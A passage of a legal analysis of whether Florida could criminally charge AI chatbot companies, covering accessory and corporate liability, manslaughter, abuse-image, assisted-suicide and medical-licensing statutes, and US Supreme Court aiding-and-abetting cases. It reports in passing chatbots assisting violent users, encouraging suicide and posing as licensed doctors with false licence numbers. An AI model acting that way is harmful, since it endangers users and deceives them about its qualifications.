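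Press accounts give few details of ChatGPT's answers. The American Bazaar reported that when Abugharbieh asked about a body, ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, and he then asked how anyone would find out. WUSF's account could mean that the warning was a response to his question about the gun. State Attorney Suzy Lopez, whose office is prosecuting him, said that he later got answers to his questions, but she cited the conversation as evidence that he had planned the killings, not that ChatGPT had helped. Any answers about guns would have been of little use in a stabbing. The published evidence that ChatGPT assisted is much weaker in this case than in the Tallahassee case.

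A separate Florida statute, section 777.03, covers help given after a crime. An accessory after the fact gives an offender any aid, knowing that he has committed a felony and intending that he avoid or escape detection, arrest, trial or punishment. The accessory need not have wanted the crime to happen and is not guilty of the crime itself. Being an accessory to a capital felony, such as first-degree murder, is a first-degree felony. In Staten's case, the Florida Supreme Court held that nobody can be both a principal and an accessory after the fact to the same crime, and ordered the lower court to throw out her accessory convictions.

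Whether a helper is guilty of the crime itself depends on when they agreed to help as well as when they helped. Staten drove the robbers away after the shooting, but she was a principal because she had joined the plan beforehand. Similarly, a friend who promised before a murder to hide the body could be guilty of the murder, while one who hid it after first hearing of the murder the next day would be an accessory. Useful advice about disposing of a body, given before the students disappeared, might therefore have counted as help with the murders if the adviser had intended them. An answer on 19 April about tracing a phone could only have been aid to someone who had already committed a crime.

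The word "aid" in section 777.03 is broad enough to cover such an answer if it was useful. Explaining a police term would probably not qualify, since it does little to help anyone escape. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the helper knew of the felony and wanted the offender to get away with it. None of the published questions contains a confession, and no report suggests that an OpenAI employee read them before the arrest. The company therefore has much the same defense against an accessory charge as against a murder charge.

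Uthmeier has not said whether his proposal would cover help given after a crime. State AG Report's phrase "involved in a crime" might include it. Aiding and abetting ordinarily does not, so a bill limited to aiding and abetting would not cover anything ChatGPT told Abugharbieh after the students died.

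## The SabreTech prosecution and how Florida convicts a company

Florida has charged a company with murder before. In July 1999, state prosecutors in Miami charged SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance contractor, with murdering the 110 people who died when ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Everglades on 11 May 1996. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone at SabreTech had wanted the plane to crash.

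ValuJet had sent SabreTech three used jets to overhaul. *United States of America v. SabreTech, Inc* (2001), a ruling by the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court in a parallel case, describes what happened next. Mechanics removed oxygen generators past their 12-year service life. These canisters supply passengers' masks in an emergency, and they get extremely hot when they go off, as ValuJet's work orders warned. A mechanic noticed that there were no safety caps for the old generators, but his supervisor told him to set the generators aside and carry on. The caps would have cost $9.16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Contractor Charged in Death of 110 on Valujet* (1999). The mechanics taped down the cords that set the generators off and left them in boxes in the hangar for six weeks. A shipping clerk then repacked them in bubble wrap and listed them as empty on the shipping ticket.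 The next day they went into the hold of Flight 592, which caught fire shortly after take-off.

The state charged SabreTech with 110 counts of third-degree murder, 110 of manslaughter and one of illegally transporting hazardous waste. Third-degree murder in Florida is an unlawful killing, without intent to cause death, by someone who is committing a felony outside a specified list. The list, in the Florida Senate's *Chapter 782 Homicide* (2025), includes arson, robbery and burglary, which lead to more serious murder charges. The murder counts therefore needed an underlying felony, and TIME's *The ValuJet Crash Explodes Into Criminal Charges* reported that prosecutors relied on the alleged unlawful transport of hazardous waste, meaning SabreTech's shipment of the generators.

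Prosecutors using this theory must still prove the mental state the underlying felony requires, which can be fairly low. A Florida hazardous-waste felony, for example, covers people who act knowingly or with "reckless indifference or gross careless disregard for human health". In *State v. Garay* (2001), a trial judge had dismissed charges under that law because he thought it punished ordinary carelessness. Florida's Second District Court of Appeal reinstated them because the quoted words require much more than ordinary carelessness. Press reports do not say whether prosecutors used the same law against SabreTech.

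The state's case ended in a plea, so it never went to trial and no appeals court ruled on whether the murder theory was sound. On 7 December 2001, SabreTech pleaded no contest to the hazardous materials charge and prosecutors dropped the other 220, according to News On 6's *Victims' relatives critical of airline repair company's plea bargain in ValuJet crash* (2001). Its parent company, Sabreliner, gave $250,000 each to an air safety group and the United Way. The prosecutor, Gary Winston, said a trial would gain little because a murder or manslaughter conviction would have brought only a fine that nobody would pay. SabreTech had been out of business for two years, and its lawyer later put its net worth at minus $22 million, CBS News reported.

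The federal case did go to trial. The jury acquitted SabreTech of conspiracy, false statements and wilfully shipping hazardous materials, but convicted it on eight counts of doing so recklessly and one of wilfully failing to train its staff. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the eight reckless counts because the safety regulations behind them had been issued under a statute that punished only wilful violations, and prosecutors had tried to enforce them through another statute that also punished reckless ones. The court added that SabreTech's staff "committed mistakes, but they did not commit crimes". The case is a warning to whoever drafts Uthmeier's bill, because prosecutors lost eight of their nine convictions, in a case over 110 deaths, by charging a mental state that didn't match the rules.

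SabreTech's lawyer, Kenneth Quinn, thought prosecutors should not have brought either case. In Smithsonian magazine's *Why Airline Crashes Aren't Criminal*, he argued that the company had already paid more than $14 million in uninsured costs and lost its business. He also complained that prosecutors had used mechanics' truthful statements to accident investigators against them, which would discourage other witnesses from talking. Quinn was not neutral, but his second argument is serious. If prosecutors could use an AI company's internal safety tests to convict it, the company might run fewer tests or write less down.

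### When an employee's crime becomes the company's

Florida's criminal statutes can apply to companies because the state's general definition of "person" includes corporations "where the context will permit", according to the Florida Senate's *1.01 Definitions* (2026). A company charged with a crime that seems to suit only human beings could argue that the context does not permit including corporations. If that argument fails, prosecutors have to show that some human being's actions, and knowledge or intent, count as the company's own.

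The Florida District Court of Appeal's *State v. Municipal Auto Sales, Inc.* (1969) sets a three-part test for holding a company criminally liable for an employee's illegal act. The act must be related to the job and committed in the course of it, it must further the company's business, and the company must have authorised or acquiesced in it. Two car salesmen had allegedly agreed to sell a woman a used Corvair for $1,150, had her sign a blank contract, and later filled in a price of $1,547. The trial judge dismissed the charges against the dealership, but the appeals court reinstated them because the dealership had allegedly taken the money knowingly and so had acquiesced in the fraud.

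Four years later another Florida court, the Second District Court of Appeal, was less demanding in *West Valley Estates, Inc. v. State* (1973). A land company had been convicted of dredging beyond the limits of its permit after the manager of its Florida operation told a contractor to exceed them. Neither the president nor the board had authorised this or known about it, and the company called the manager a "mere salaried employee". The court upheld the conviction. It said that a company is liable for the crimes of an agent to whom it has given authority to act for it in that part of its business, whether or not he is an officer. It contrasted the case with a New York one in which fur salesmen might have kept the money for themselves, whereas the dredged earth had gone onto the company's land.

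An employee's knowledge can count even when the employee is junior. In *Franzone v. State* (2011), a driver asked a towing company to return his car, which the law required it to do within an hour of a proper request. He had spoken only to the dispatcher. Florida's Second District Court of Appeal suggested that the dispatcher's knowledge of the request might be enough to make the company guilty, but it did not have to decide this because prosecutors had charged only the owner.

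### Adding up what several employees knew

Perhaps nobody at SabreTech knew everything that made the shipment dangerous. The mechanics knew that the generators had no caps, the work orders included a warning about heat, and the clerk's paperwork listed the canisters as empty. Prosecutors in such a case would like to argue that the company knew everything its employees knew between them, which lawyers call collective knowledge.

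The best-known decision in favour of the idea came in 1987, when the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, the bank knew them all. The appeals court approved, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff. Other courts have been more sceptical. In a 2010 civil fraud decision, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge by combining what innocent employees knew.

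It is unclear whether Florida courts would accept collective knowledge, which combines what several employees each knew and attributes it to the company. The dredging and car cases did not raise the question, because the people who carried out the acts allegedly had all the required knowledge themselves. Federal decisions would not bind a Florida court applying Florida's criminal law. Even a court that accepted collective knowledge would probably not extend it to intent. If no employee wanted to help a killer, combining what they knew would not show that the company intended to.

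At OpenAI, this would matter most if different teams had seen different warning signs. One employee might have known that ChatGPT answered questions about guns too readily, and another might have seen an alert about a particular user. Even together, they would not have known that the user was about to kill someone.

Prosecutors can sometimes prove a company's knowledge from its documents instead. Such evidence supported the one federal conviction that SabreTech failed to overturn, for not training its staff. The company had a manual on handling hazardous materials, and several employees testified that they had received no training in it. The Eleventh Circuit held that jurors could infer from the manual that SabreTech knew about the rules and knew it should have told its employees. Uthmeier's subpoena for OpenAI's policies on threats and reporting could produce similar evidence. A policy that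 nobody followed would show that the company understood the general danger, but not that it knew about any particular user.

### A chatbot as the company's agent

Florida's rules would work fairly well if an employee had been involved. If a reviewer at the company read the Tampa burglar's messages and left his account open, a court could treat her knowledge as the company's, because reading such messages was her job. Prosecutors would still have to prove the intent that section 777.011 requires of anyone who aids a crime.

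The rules would be of little use to prosecutors if nobody at the company read the messages. The decisions are about employees and agents, and the statutory definition of "person" covers individuals, companies and "all other groups or combinations", but doesn't mention software. Prosecutors could instead call the chatbot a tool and argue that a company offering it to the public gives the advice it produces, just as a bank sends the letters its machines mail out. That would make the answer an act of the company, but it wouldn't supply a mental state, because a tool has none. Prosecutors would still have to find a guilty human being inside the company or get the Legislature to change what they must prove.

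MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposed that a company should be liable when its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. He cited a case in which Air Canada was held responsible for a chatbot's bad advice about refunds, and compared his rule to judging self-driving cars by what a reasonable human driver would have done.

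This works best in civil cases, where the question is often whether someone took reasonable care. In a criminal case, a human adviser's guilt usually depends on what he knew and wanted, which his words alone may not reveal. A statute based on MacCarthy's rule would have to specify what the imaginary human adviser knew. An adviser who had seen only the burglar's question about patio doors might be innocent, while one who had also read about his plan to burgle a house that night would probably be guilty.

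Uthmeier's proposal would attribute the chatbot's answers to the company by statute. Prosecutors could then prove that the company had practical control over the chatbot and that the chatbot took part in a crime, without finding an employee who broke the law.

But the company might still avoid conviction if the bill didn't specify a mental state. The towing law in Franzone's case didn't specify one either, and the court noted that Florida judges ordinarily presume the Legislature meant to require knowledge unless it indicated otherwise. Judges who applied the same presumption to Uthmeier's law would ask what the company knew, and prosecutors would again have to look for an employee who had that knowledge. To avoid that, the bill would have to clearly impose strict liability, or punish a company's own recklessness or negligence in deciding how to build and release its chatbot. FOX 13 reported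 that Uthmeier wants companies to answer for how their technology is "designed, controlled and used", which fits the second approach better.

A California law, AB 316, takes a narrower approach. Since January 2026, it has barred civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. The law creates no new ground for suing, so plaintiffs must still prove negligence or whatever else their claim requires.

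Uthmeier's proposal would go further, because it would create a crime. Copying AB 316 into Florida's criminal law would achieve much less. OpenAI could no longer blame ChatGPT for acting on its own, but prosecutors would still have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, and the company could argue that they had not.

### Manslaughter by culpable negligence

Florida already has one serious crime, manslaughter, that a company could commit without intending the killing or meaning to help the killer. Manslaughter includes causing a death by "culpable negligence", and it is a second-degree felony with a maximum prison term of fifteen years for an individual. AFP's caution that negligence offences are often misdemeanours therefore does not apply to it.

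Culpable negligence is much worse than ordinary carelessness. The jury instruction quoted in the Florida Third District Court of Appeal's *A.C., a Juvenile v. the State of Florida* (2025) requires negligence that is "gross and flagrant" and shows something like a reckless disregard for human life. For manslaughter, the defendant must also have followed a course of conduct that it knew, or reasonably should have known, was "likely to cause death or great bodily injury". *A.C.* concerned a lesser crime, the misdemeanour of exposing someone to injury through culpable negligence. A fourteen-year-old boy had smeared deodorant gel around a classroom, and his teacher slipped and fell. The court held that the misdemeanour does not require a likelihood of death or serious injury. It would therefore be easier to prove against a chatbot company than manslaughter, but a conviction would be far less serious.

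Much would depend on what "likely" means for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Almost none of those users will kill anybody, so a company could say that death was never a likely result of answering a question about a gun. Prosecutors could reply that across so many conversations some deaths were close to certain, and that the company knew it. Both might be right. But an argument based only on the number of users would apply equally to carmakers and knife manufacturers. Prosecutors would need evidence that the company's precautions were grossly inadequate, such as a test that showed ChatGPT helping would-be killers and a decision to release it without fixing the problem.

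The prosecution of Jorge Carballo shows what such evidence looks like and how it can fail. Carballo ran a nursing home in Hollywood, Florida, that lost its air conditioning after Hurricane Irma in September 2017, and prosecutors charged him with aggravated manslaughter over nine residents' deaths. In the Broward State Attorney's Office's *State's Motion for Reconsideration of Defendant's Motion for Judgment of Acquittal* (2023), they said that he had not followed his own emergency plan, which called for staff to take residents' temperatures every four hours. They also said that he had too few fans and portable coolers, and that he left in charge an employee who was working his first shift as a supervisor. According to the motion, when staff sent messages saying that patients did not look well, he replied about payments that the home stood to lose.

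Even so, the judge granted an acquittal before the case reached the jury. He found a "compounding series of miscalculations and entirely avoidable failures", but thought Carballo had been trying to do his best and had left residents with trained staff who could call for help. Prosecutors asked him to reconsider, arguing that they did not have to prove Carballo knew or should have known that deaths were likely. That argument is hard to reconcile with the jury instruction. An AI company could make a similar defence if it had written safety rules, trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and hired people to review flagged conversations, even if these measures had worked badly.

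Causation would be another obstacle, and probably a bigger one than under section 777.011, where a helper can be guilty even if the crime would have happened anyway. In manslaughter cases, Florida courts normally ask whether the victim would have died without the defendant's conduct. In the Florida State University case, prosecutors would have to show that Ikner would not have killed Morales and Chabba if ChatGPT had refused to answer. He already had the guns, and the published messages do not establish whether he could have used them without its advice.

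Even if they could show that, a court might decide that the gunman's own choice broke the causal link between the company and the deaths. In the Florida Third District Court of Appeal's *Hodges v. State* (1995), a sailor fired a pistol above and around a hostile crowd. Another man, who had picked up a gun earlier, dropped for cover, and his gun went off and killed his friend. The court threw out the sailor's manslaughter conviction because it considered the second man's carelessness an independent event for which it would be unfair to punish the sailor. A deliberate mass shooting seems even more independent of a company's safety settings than that accidental shot was of the sailor's gunfire.

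Under the same decision, a defendant escapes liability when the result was "beyond the scope of any fair assessment of the danger" that his conduct created. Prosecutors could reasonably answer that if a company's safety rules exist to stop its chatbot from helping people commit violence, failing to enforce them creates exactly that danger. A court that accepted this argument might let a jury decide. SabreTech's prosecutors did not face the problem in this form, since nobody had deliberately set fire to the plane.

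The same difference limits the murder theory the SabreTech prosecutors used. No account specifies whether Uthmeier's new crime would be a felony. If it were, prosecutors might argue that a company whose chatbot helped a gunman had committed a felony in which people died, and charge it with third-degree murder. But the statute requires that the person committing the felony do the killing. A separate subsection covers killings by someone else, but only for listed felonies, such as robbery. The company could argue that the gunman did the killing and that its own felony was not on that list.

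### When executives are personally guilty

Uthmeier said his office was looking at what executives had designed, intended and known. Under Florida law, executives are not guilty of a company's crime just because they run the company. A jury convicted Lisa Franzone, who co-owned the towing company, of a felony because the driver did not get his car back until the next day. The appeals court reversed the conviction, explaining that for a crime that involves knowledge or intent, prosecutors must show that an officer personally performed the criminal acts or that others did them "by his direction or permission".

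Franzone knew something about the dispute. The dispatcher called her at home around midnight to say that the driver was demanding they return his car to the parking lot they had towed it from, which the law did not require. The dispatcher called again at three in the morning to say that the driver would come the next day. But nobody had told her that the driver was ready to collect the car with the right documents, so she had not knowingly refused him. An OpenAI executive who had heard that some users asked ChatGPT about violence would be in a similar position.

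To convict an executive of manslaughter by culpable negligence, prosecutors would have to prove that his own decisions were grossly negligent, but not that he knew about any particular user. Carballo faced trial on that basis because he had personally chosen how to prepare for the storm and whom to leave in charge. In a large AI company, dozens of people may share a decision to release a model, and each can say that somebody else was responsible for safety. An executive who overruled a written warning from the safety staff would be much easier to prosecute than one who never received it.

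SabreTech's managers mostly avoided prosecution. In a 1999 AVweb column, an aviation lawyer noted that the state had apparently charged no executives or employees, and for that reason doubted that the case would deter anyone. A federal grand jury did indict the director of maintenance, Daniel Gonzalez, accusing him of pressing workers to skip steps and falsely swear that they had finished the work, but the trial jury acquitted him on all counts.

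Uthmeier's proposal as announced would punish only companies, but their executives might still be prosecuted. The Franzone court said that an officer or employee who commits or authorises the acts that make up a crime can be criminally liable for it. If the new crime were releasing a chatbot in reckless disregard of the danger, for instance, an executive who ordered the release with the same disregard could be charged along with the company, unless the bill said that only companies could commit the offence.

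## Abuse images, suicide and medical advice under existing Florida offences

At the Tampa press conference, Uthmeier and Glass also raised AI-generated sexual images of children, chatbots that encourage suicide and chatbots that give medical advice. Florida already has a criminal offence relevant to each. The offences require very different mental states, and the law on abuse images comes closest to letting prosecutors charge an AI company without finding an employee who meant harm.

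### Abuse images and HB 1159

Florida law divides sexual images of children into two groups. "Child sexual abuse material" shows a real minor or portrays an identifiable one, such as when someone alters a classmate's photograph with an AI tool. "Generated" material portrays a fictitious person whom a reasonable person would take for a real person under 18. Section 827.072 of the Florida Statutes covers generated material, and the Legislature toughened it in 2026 through HB 1159. The House passed the bill by 105 votes to 0 on 3 March and the Senate by 37 to 0 on 9 March, according to the official history in the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 1159* (2026). DeSantis approved it on 31 March, and it took effect on 1 July.

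The bill's text, in the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 1159* (2026), sets out three offences involving generated material:

- intentionally creating it, now a second-degree felony instead of a third-degree one;
- transmitting it to another person, a new second-degree felony, if the sender "knew or reasonably should have known" what it was; and
- knowingly possessing, controlling or intentionally viewing it, still a third-degree felony.

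A second-degree felony carries up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and a third-degree felony up to five years and $5,000, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

In The Alligator's *A new Florida law makes the creation of AI-generated sexual material* (2026), Gainesville detective Christopher King said the new law made charges easier because police no longer had to determine whether an AI image was based on a real child. Florida had already removed that obstacle, because the 2025 version of section 827.072 (Florida Statutes, *Generated child pornography*, 2025) covered fictitious people. Whether an image shows a real child still affects sentencing, because HB 1159 made possessing images of real or identifiable children a second-degree felony but left possession of generated images a third-degree felony.

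Uthmeier's office cites two prosecutions, both of individuals, in its April press release on the OpenAI investigation. It says one man received a 135-year prison sentence for possessing abuse material, some of it AI-generated, and another defendant was at the time facing 100 charges, 46 of them over AI-generated material. Such totals are possible because Florida treats each image a person possesses as a separate offence. The release mentions no charge against a company that supplied an AI tool.

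HB 1159 does not mention such companies either. The creation offence fits the user who requested the image, since he intended to produce it. To convict the company of creating it, prosecutors would have to show that someone there intended the tool to produce such images. They might be able to show this if the company had advertised the tool for that purpose, but would be unlikely to if it made a general image generator whose filters had failed.

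The transmission offence is much more promising for prosecutors. It borrows a definition of "transmit" that includes sending an image over the internet and causing its delivery, which is what an AI company's servers do when they return an image to a user. It also applies to a sender outside Florida if the recipient is in the state. Its "reasonably should have known" wording sets a negligence standard. Read literally, the offence would cover a Californian company whose tool sent an abuse image to a user in Tampa, even if no employee had seen the request, provided the company should have known what it was sending.

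The company would have a reasonable defence if failures were rare, since it might have had no reason to suspect a particular transmission. The defence would be much weaker if the company had kept its tool running after repeated reports that it was producing such images. The company might also argue that the Legislature meant only human offenders, since the section uses "he or she" for the sender, but Florida's general definition of "person" includes corporations where the context permits.

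A separate section, 847.0137, applies the same "should have known" standard to images of real or identifiable children. It exempts "subscription-based transmissions such as list servers" (email lists). An AI company that charges a monthly fee could claim this exemption, although the email-list example suggests that legislators meant something narrower. The exemption applies only to that section, so it would not help a company that sent generated images of fictitious children.

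The creation offence also poses a legal risk for companies that test their filters. An employee who tested a filter by asking the company's own tool for abuse images, and got one, could be guilty of intentionally creating it. Section 827.072 makes an exception only for law enforcement investigations, and that exception covers possession, control and viewing but not creation. A bill that punished companies for poor precautions would give them more reason to run such tests, so its drafter would have good reason to add an exception for testing.

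Glass said in Tampa that legislation might be needed to combat these images, CBS News reported. He called the material "dangerous and deeply damaging, even when fabricated", according to The Capitolist. Neither outlet explained what HB 1159, then two months old, had left out. The gap probably doesn't involve users, because prosecutors can already charge them with creating, sending or possessing the images. A new law could change more for companies, by making them liable for a tool's part in creating an image as well as for sending it.

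### Chatbots that encourage suicide

Helping someone commit suicide has been a crime in Florida since 1868, although suicide itself is not. The state's Supreme Court explained this in *Krischer v. McIver*, a case about doctor-assisted suicide. Section 782.08 of the Florida Statutes, *Assisting self-murder* (2025), applies to "every person deliberately assisting another in the commission of self-murder" and makes the offence manslaughter, a second-degree felony.

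Under a standard jury instruction that the Florida Supreme Court authorised in 2019, prosecutors must prove that the victim is dead, that the victim committed self-murder (voluntarily and intentionally taking one's own life), and that the defendant deliberately assisted. The instruction does not define "deliberately", and the court expressed no opinion on whether it was legally correct.

In ordinary usage, to assist deliberately is to help on purpose, so the helper would have to know that the other person planned to die and choose to help. Someone who helped without knowing of the plan would not be guilty, and someone who carelessly failed to notice it probably would not be either. The required mental state is therefore close to the one for aiding a crime under section 777.011, and much harder to prove than negligence, which is the standard for transmitting abuse images.

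It is also unclear whether encouragement counts as assistance under section 782.08. A neighbouring statute, *Commercial exploitation of self-murder*, bans assisting a suicide for commercial or entertainment purposes, and defines "deliberately assisting" as a public act intended to do any of several things, including "advocate, or encourage". Prosecutors could argue that legislators understood assistance to include encouragement. A defendant could answer that legislators wrote that definition only for the neighbouring statute and left section 782.08 without one. The jury instruction slightly supports the defendant, because it takes its definition of self-murder from the neighbouring statute but not the definition of deliberate assistance.

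The neighbouring statute would be of little direct use against a chatbot company, even though the company operates commercially, because a private conversation is not a public act. The statute would also require the company to have intended to help or encourage the suicide.

CBS News reported that Uthmeier cited incidents in which chatbots encouraged users to take their own lives. Prosecutors could charge a person who knowingly helped a friend do so, but if a chatbot had helped, they would have to find somebody at the company who had acted deliberately. Relatives have instead filed civil suits, such as the Garcia suit over a Florida teenager's suicide.

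Uthmeier's proposal might not change this. A law that punished companies whose chatbots "aid or abet" crimes would not apply to helping with suicide, because suicide is not a crime. The wording about chatbots that "break the law" would work better, since a bill could treat the chatbot's words as the company's own assistance under section 782.08. But that section requires the assistance to be deliberate, which would still protect the company unless the bill set a lower standard, such as recklessness.

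### Medical advice and the unlicensed practice of medicine

Section 456.065 makes it a third-degree felony to practise a health care profession without an active Florida licence, or to attempt or offer to do so. Presenting oneself as able to practise counts as an offer, whatever the means of communication. If the unlicensed practice results in serious bodily injury, the offence is a second-degree felony. The minimum penalty in either case is a $1,000 fine and a year's incarceration. The section does not specify a mental state, so judges would probably presume, as in Franzone's towing case, that the defendant must at least have known what it was doing.

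Florida defines the practice of medicine as diagnosis, treatment, operation or prescription for any human disease, pain, injury or other physical or mental condition. Suppose a woman in Tampa describes a rash to a chatbot, which names a disease and recommends a cream. Taken literally, that is diagnosis and treatment. A medical encyclopaedia might lead her to the same disease and cream, and nobody would accuse its publisher of practising medicine, but the chatbot responds to her own symptoms, as a doctor would. A court could decide either way, probably depending partly on whether the chatbot had warned her that it was not a doctor or had claimed to be one.

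Prosecutors cannot charge software, so they would have to charge the company that offers the chatbot. The company might argue that the mandatory year of incarceration shows the Legislature meant the offence to apply only to human beings. That argument seems weak, because a court could still impose the fine, and because the same reasoning would protect a company that ran a clinic staffed by unlicensed people.

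Officials in other states have begun to apply their medical licensing laws to AI. In January 2025 California's attorney general advised that only human professionals can hold a licence to practise medicine there, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). That advice rules out a licensed chatbot, but does not establish which answers count as practising medicine.

Pennsylvania went further on 1 May 2026, when its State Board of Medicine filed a civil suit against Character Technologies, whose website Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. The National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026) reports that the board accused the company of practising medicine unlawfully and asked a court to order it to stop offering characters that claim to be health professionals.

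False medical licence numbers are central to Pennsylvania's case, and other companies' chatbots give them too. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* that characters on five other websites claimed to be licensed in the state and gave false numbers when asked. The reporter used ready-made characters where possible, but sometimes had to enter a description to create a doctor. A company has a better defence when the user created the doctor, because the user asked for the pretence.

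In Florida, a company would be easiest to prosecute if its chatbot called itself a licensed doctor, because under section 456.065 holding oneself out as able to practise counts as offering to practise. Prosecutors would still need to show that the company was responsible for the claim and knew about it. This would be easier if the company had designed or advertised the doctor character. A company whose general chatbot answered health questions and advised users to see a doctor would be much harder to prosecute.

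Reports differ on what Uthmeier wants from the Florida Board of Medicine, which licenses and disciplines doctors. Perry reported that he would call on it to investigate chatbots for unlawfully practising medicine. FOX 13 reported that his office was already working with the Board on an investigation, and CBS News that he would work with the Board to develop rules. By early December 2026, the press had not reported a response from the Board, findings from an investigation or any proposed rules.

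An investigation could support charges under existing law, while rules might clarify when a chatbot's answers count as medical practice. The Board can make rules under the Florida Statutes chapter *Medical Practice* (2025), but it cannot create a crime. It is also not the obvious body to act against an unlicensed company. A 2025 Florida House of Representatives staff analysis of a bill on doctors' titles identifies the Department of Health as the agency that pursues remedies for unlicensed practice, so the Board might have to refer any case it found.

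Uthmeier also said that his office had identified people who followed a chatbot's medical advice and suffered adverse effects, FOX 13 reported. The news reports do not describe the cases. Prosecutors could seek a second-degree felony conviction if they could prove that advice amounting to medical practice had caused a serious injury, but minor side effects would not be enough.

Florida legislators have considered a narrower restriction, *HB 281* (Florida House of Representatives, 2026), which would have prohibited the use of AI, with exceptions, in psychology, clinical social work, marriage and family therapy, and mental health counselling. In November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) did not include Florida.

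As with suicide, a law limited to aiding and abetting would add little on medical advice, because there is usually no human offender for the chatbot to help. A patient commits no crime by asking about her rash or following the answer. A law covering chatbots that themselves "break the law" could apply, but prosecutors would still have to show that the answer was unlicensed practice. CBS News described medical advice as a separate part of Uthmeier's plan, so he may intend to address it through the Board instead of the bill.

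In the table, "company" means the business that offers the chatbot or image tool. The last column depends on wording that Uthmeier has not released.

| Harm | Can prosecutors charge the user today? | Can they charge the company today? | What the proposal would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated abuse images | Yes, for creating, sending or possessing them | Possibly, for sending them, if it should have known what they were | Possible liability for the tool's part in creating them |
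| Encouraging suicide | No | Only if it deliberately assisted, so in practice usually neither | Nothing if limited to aiding crimes; otherwise possible liability for the chatbot's words |
| Medical advice | No, for seeking or following it | Possibly, especially if the chatbot posed as a doctor | Little if limited to aiding crimes; otherwise possibly monitorship and suspension |

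## How "aiding" could be defined

If Uthmeier's bill punished companies whose chatbots "aid or abet" crimes but did not define those words, Florida's courts would probably apply their existing intent requirement. The bill would therefore need its own definition to cover automated answers that no employee has read.

### Choices for the drafter

The bill has to specify what the company did wrong. It could punish the chatbot's answer, the company's decision to release the chatbot, or the training that led it to answer that way. If the crime is the answer, prosecutors have to show what someone at the company knew or intended when the chatbot gave it, and usually no employee was monitoring the conversation. They can use months of test results and emails from the people who decided to release the chatbot if the crime is the release.

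The drafter also has to decide whether failing to act can count as aiding. Ordinarily it doesn't, but the bill could require companies to report threats and punish those that don't. In *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, Rinkerman (2026) says one of the core issues in the Florida cases is whether chatbot providers have any duty to identify likely misuse and badly motivated users.

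Besides choosing a mental state from the usual scale, which runs from strict liability to intent, the bill must specify whose mental state matters and what it must relate to. A company might "know" something because a reviewer read one user's threat, or because its safety team had found that the chatbot often helps people who announce a crime. A bill could even treat the company as knowing everything in its chat logs, which would make a knowledge standard almost as harsh as strict liability whenever a user had told the chatbot his plans. If the bill doesn't address this, courts will fall back on Florida's rules for attributing an employee's knowledge to a company.

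Another part of the definition is how closely the chatbot's answer must be linked to the crime. The loosest test would require only that the answer had something to do with the crime, a stricter one that it helped substantially, and the strictest that the crime would not have happened without it. The choice matters most for public information. Under the strictest test, a company could nearly always avoid liability by showing that the user would have found the same facts elsewhere, an argument that would be irrelevant under the loosest. The bill should also settle whether the answer must have helped with the particular crime the user committed, and how long before the crime the chatbot can have given it.

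Finally, the bill could make reasonable safeguards a complete defence, treat them as one piece of evidence, or ignore them. A strict liability offence with such a defence would be close to a negligence offence, except that the company would probably have to prove it was careful, whereas prosecutors normally have to prove carelessness. The defence would make little sense in an offence based on intent, because a company that wanted to help a criminal should not escape conviction because it had good filters.

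A bill with a safeguards defence would have to define what counts as a safeguard. MacCarthy argues that disclaimers should not be a complete defence. He compares them to a carmaker's warning that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers should not rely on them. Refusals, human review and tests before release are better candidates, but a detailed list could soon be out of date.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

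In two recent cases, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected claims that companies serving the general public had aided other people's crimes. *Twitter v. Taamneh* concerned a federal law that lets Americans injured by international terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets it "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". After an ISIS gunman killed Nawras Alassaf at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul in 2017, his family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter, arguing that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

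A federal appeals court let the claim go ahead, but the Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing, and that the family had not alleged such participation. The case mattered beyond social media because similar claims had targeted banks, energy companies, drug makers and media outlets, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted.

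The Court accepted for the sake of argument that the companies knew ISIS supporters were using their platforms and had failed to remove them. But the companies had treated those users the same way as more than a billion others, at arm's length and with little interest in who they were. They had not given ISIS special treatment, encouragement or advice, and at most had "stood back and watched". The connection to the attack was also remote, because the family did not claim that the gunman had used the platforms or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack.

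### Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos

Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning in a case about guns. Mexico had sued seven American gunmakers in 2021, alleging that they failed to take reasonable care to keep their guns away from drug cartels. A federal law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, blocks most lawsuits against gunmakers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. It makes an exception when a gunmaker knowingly broke a law on gun sales and the violation caused the harm. Mexico tried to use the exception by alleging that the gunmakers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers.

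In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico claimed that the gun companies kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers and declined to impose controls such as a ban on bulk sales. It also claimed that they designed and marketed guns to attract cartel members, including a pistol bearing the image of the Mexican revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. In the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that none of this amounted to aiding and abetting.

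Under federal criminal law, she explained, a helper must take some active step to further the crime and must intend to make it easier to commit. In an older phrase that she quoted, the helper takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Kagan drew three limits from earlier cases:

- Aiding usually means helping with a specific crime. Someone accused of aiding a whole category of crimes must have taken part in a "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" way.
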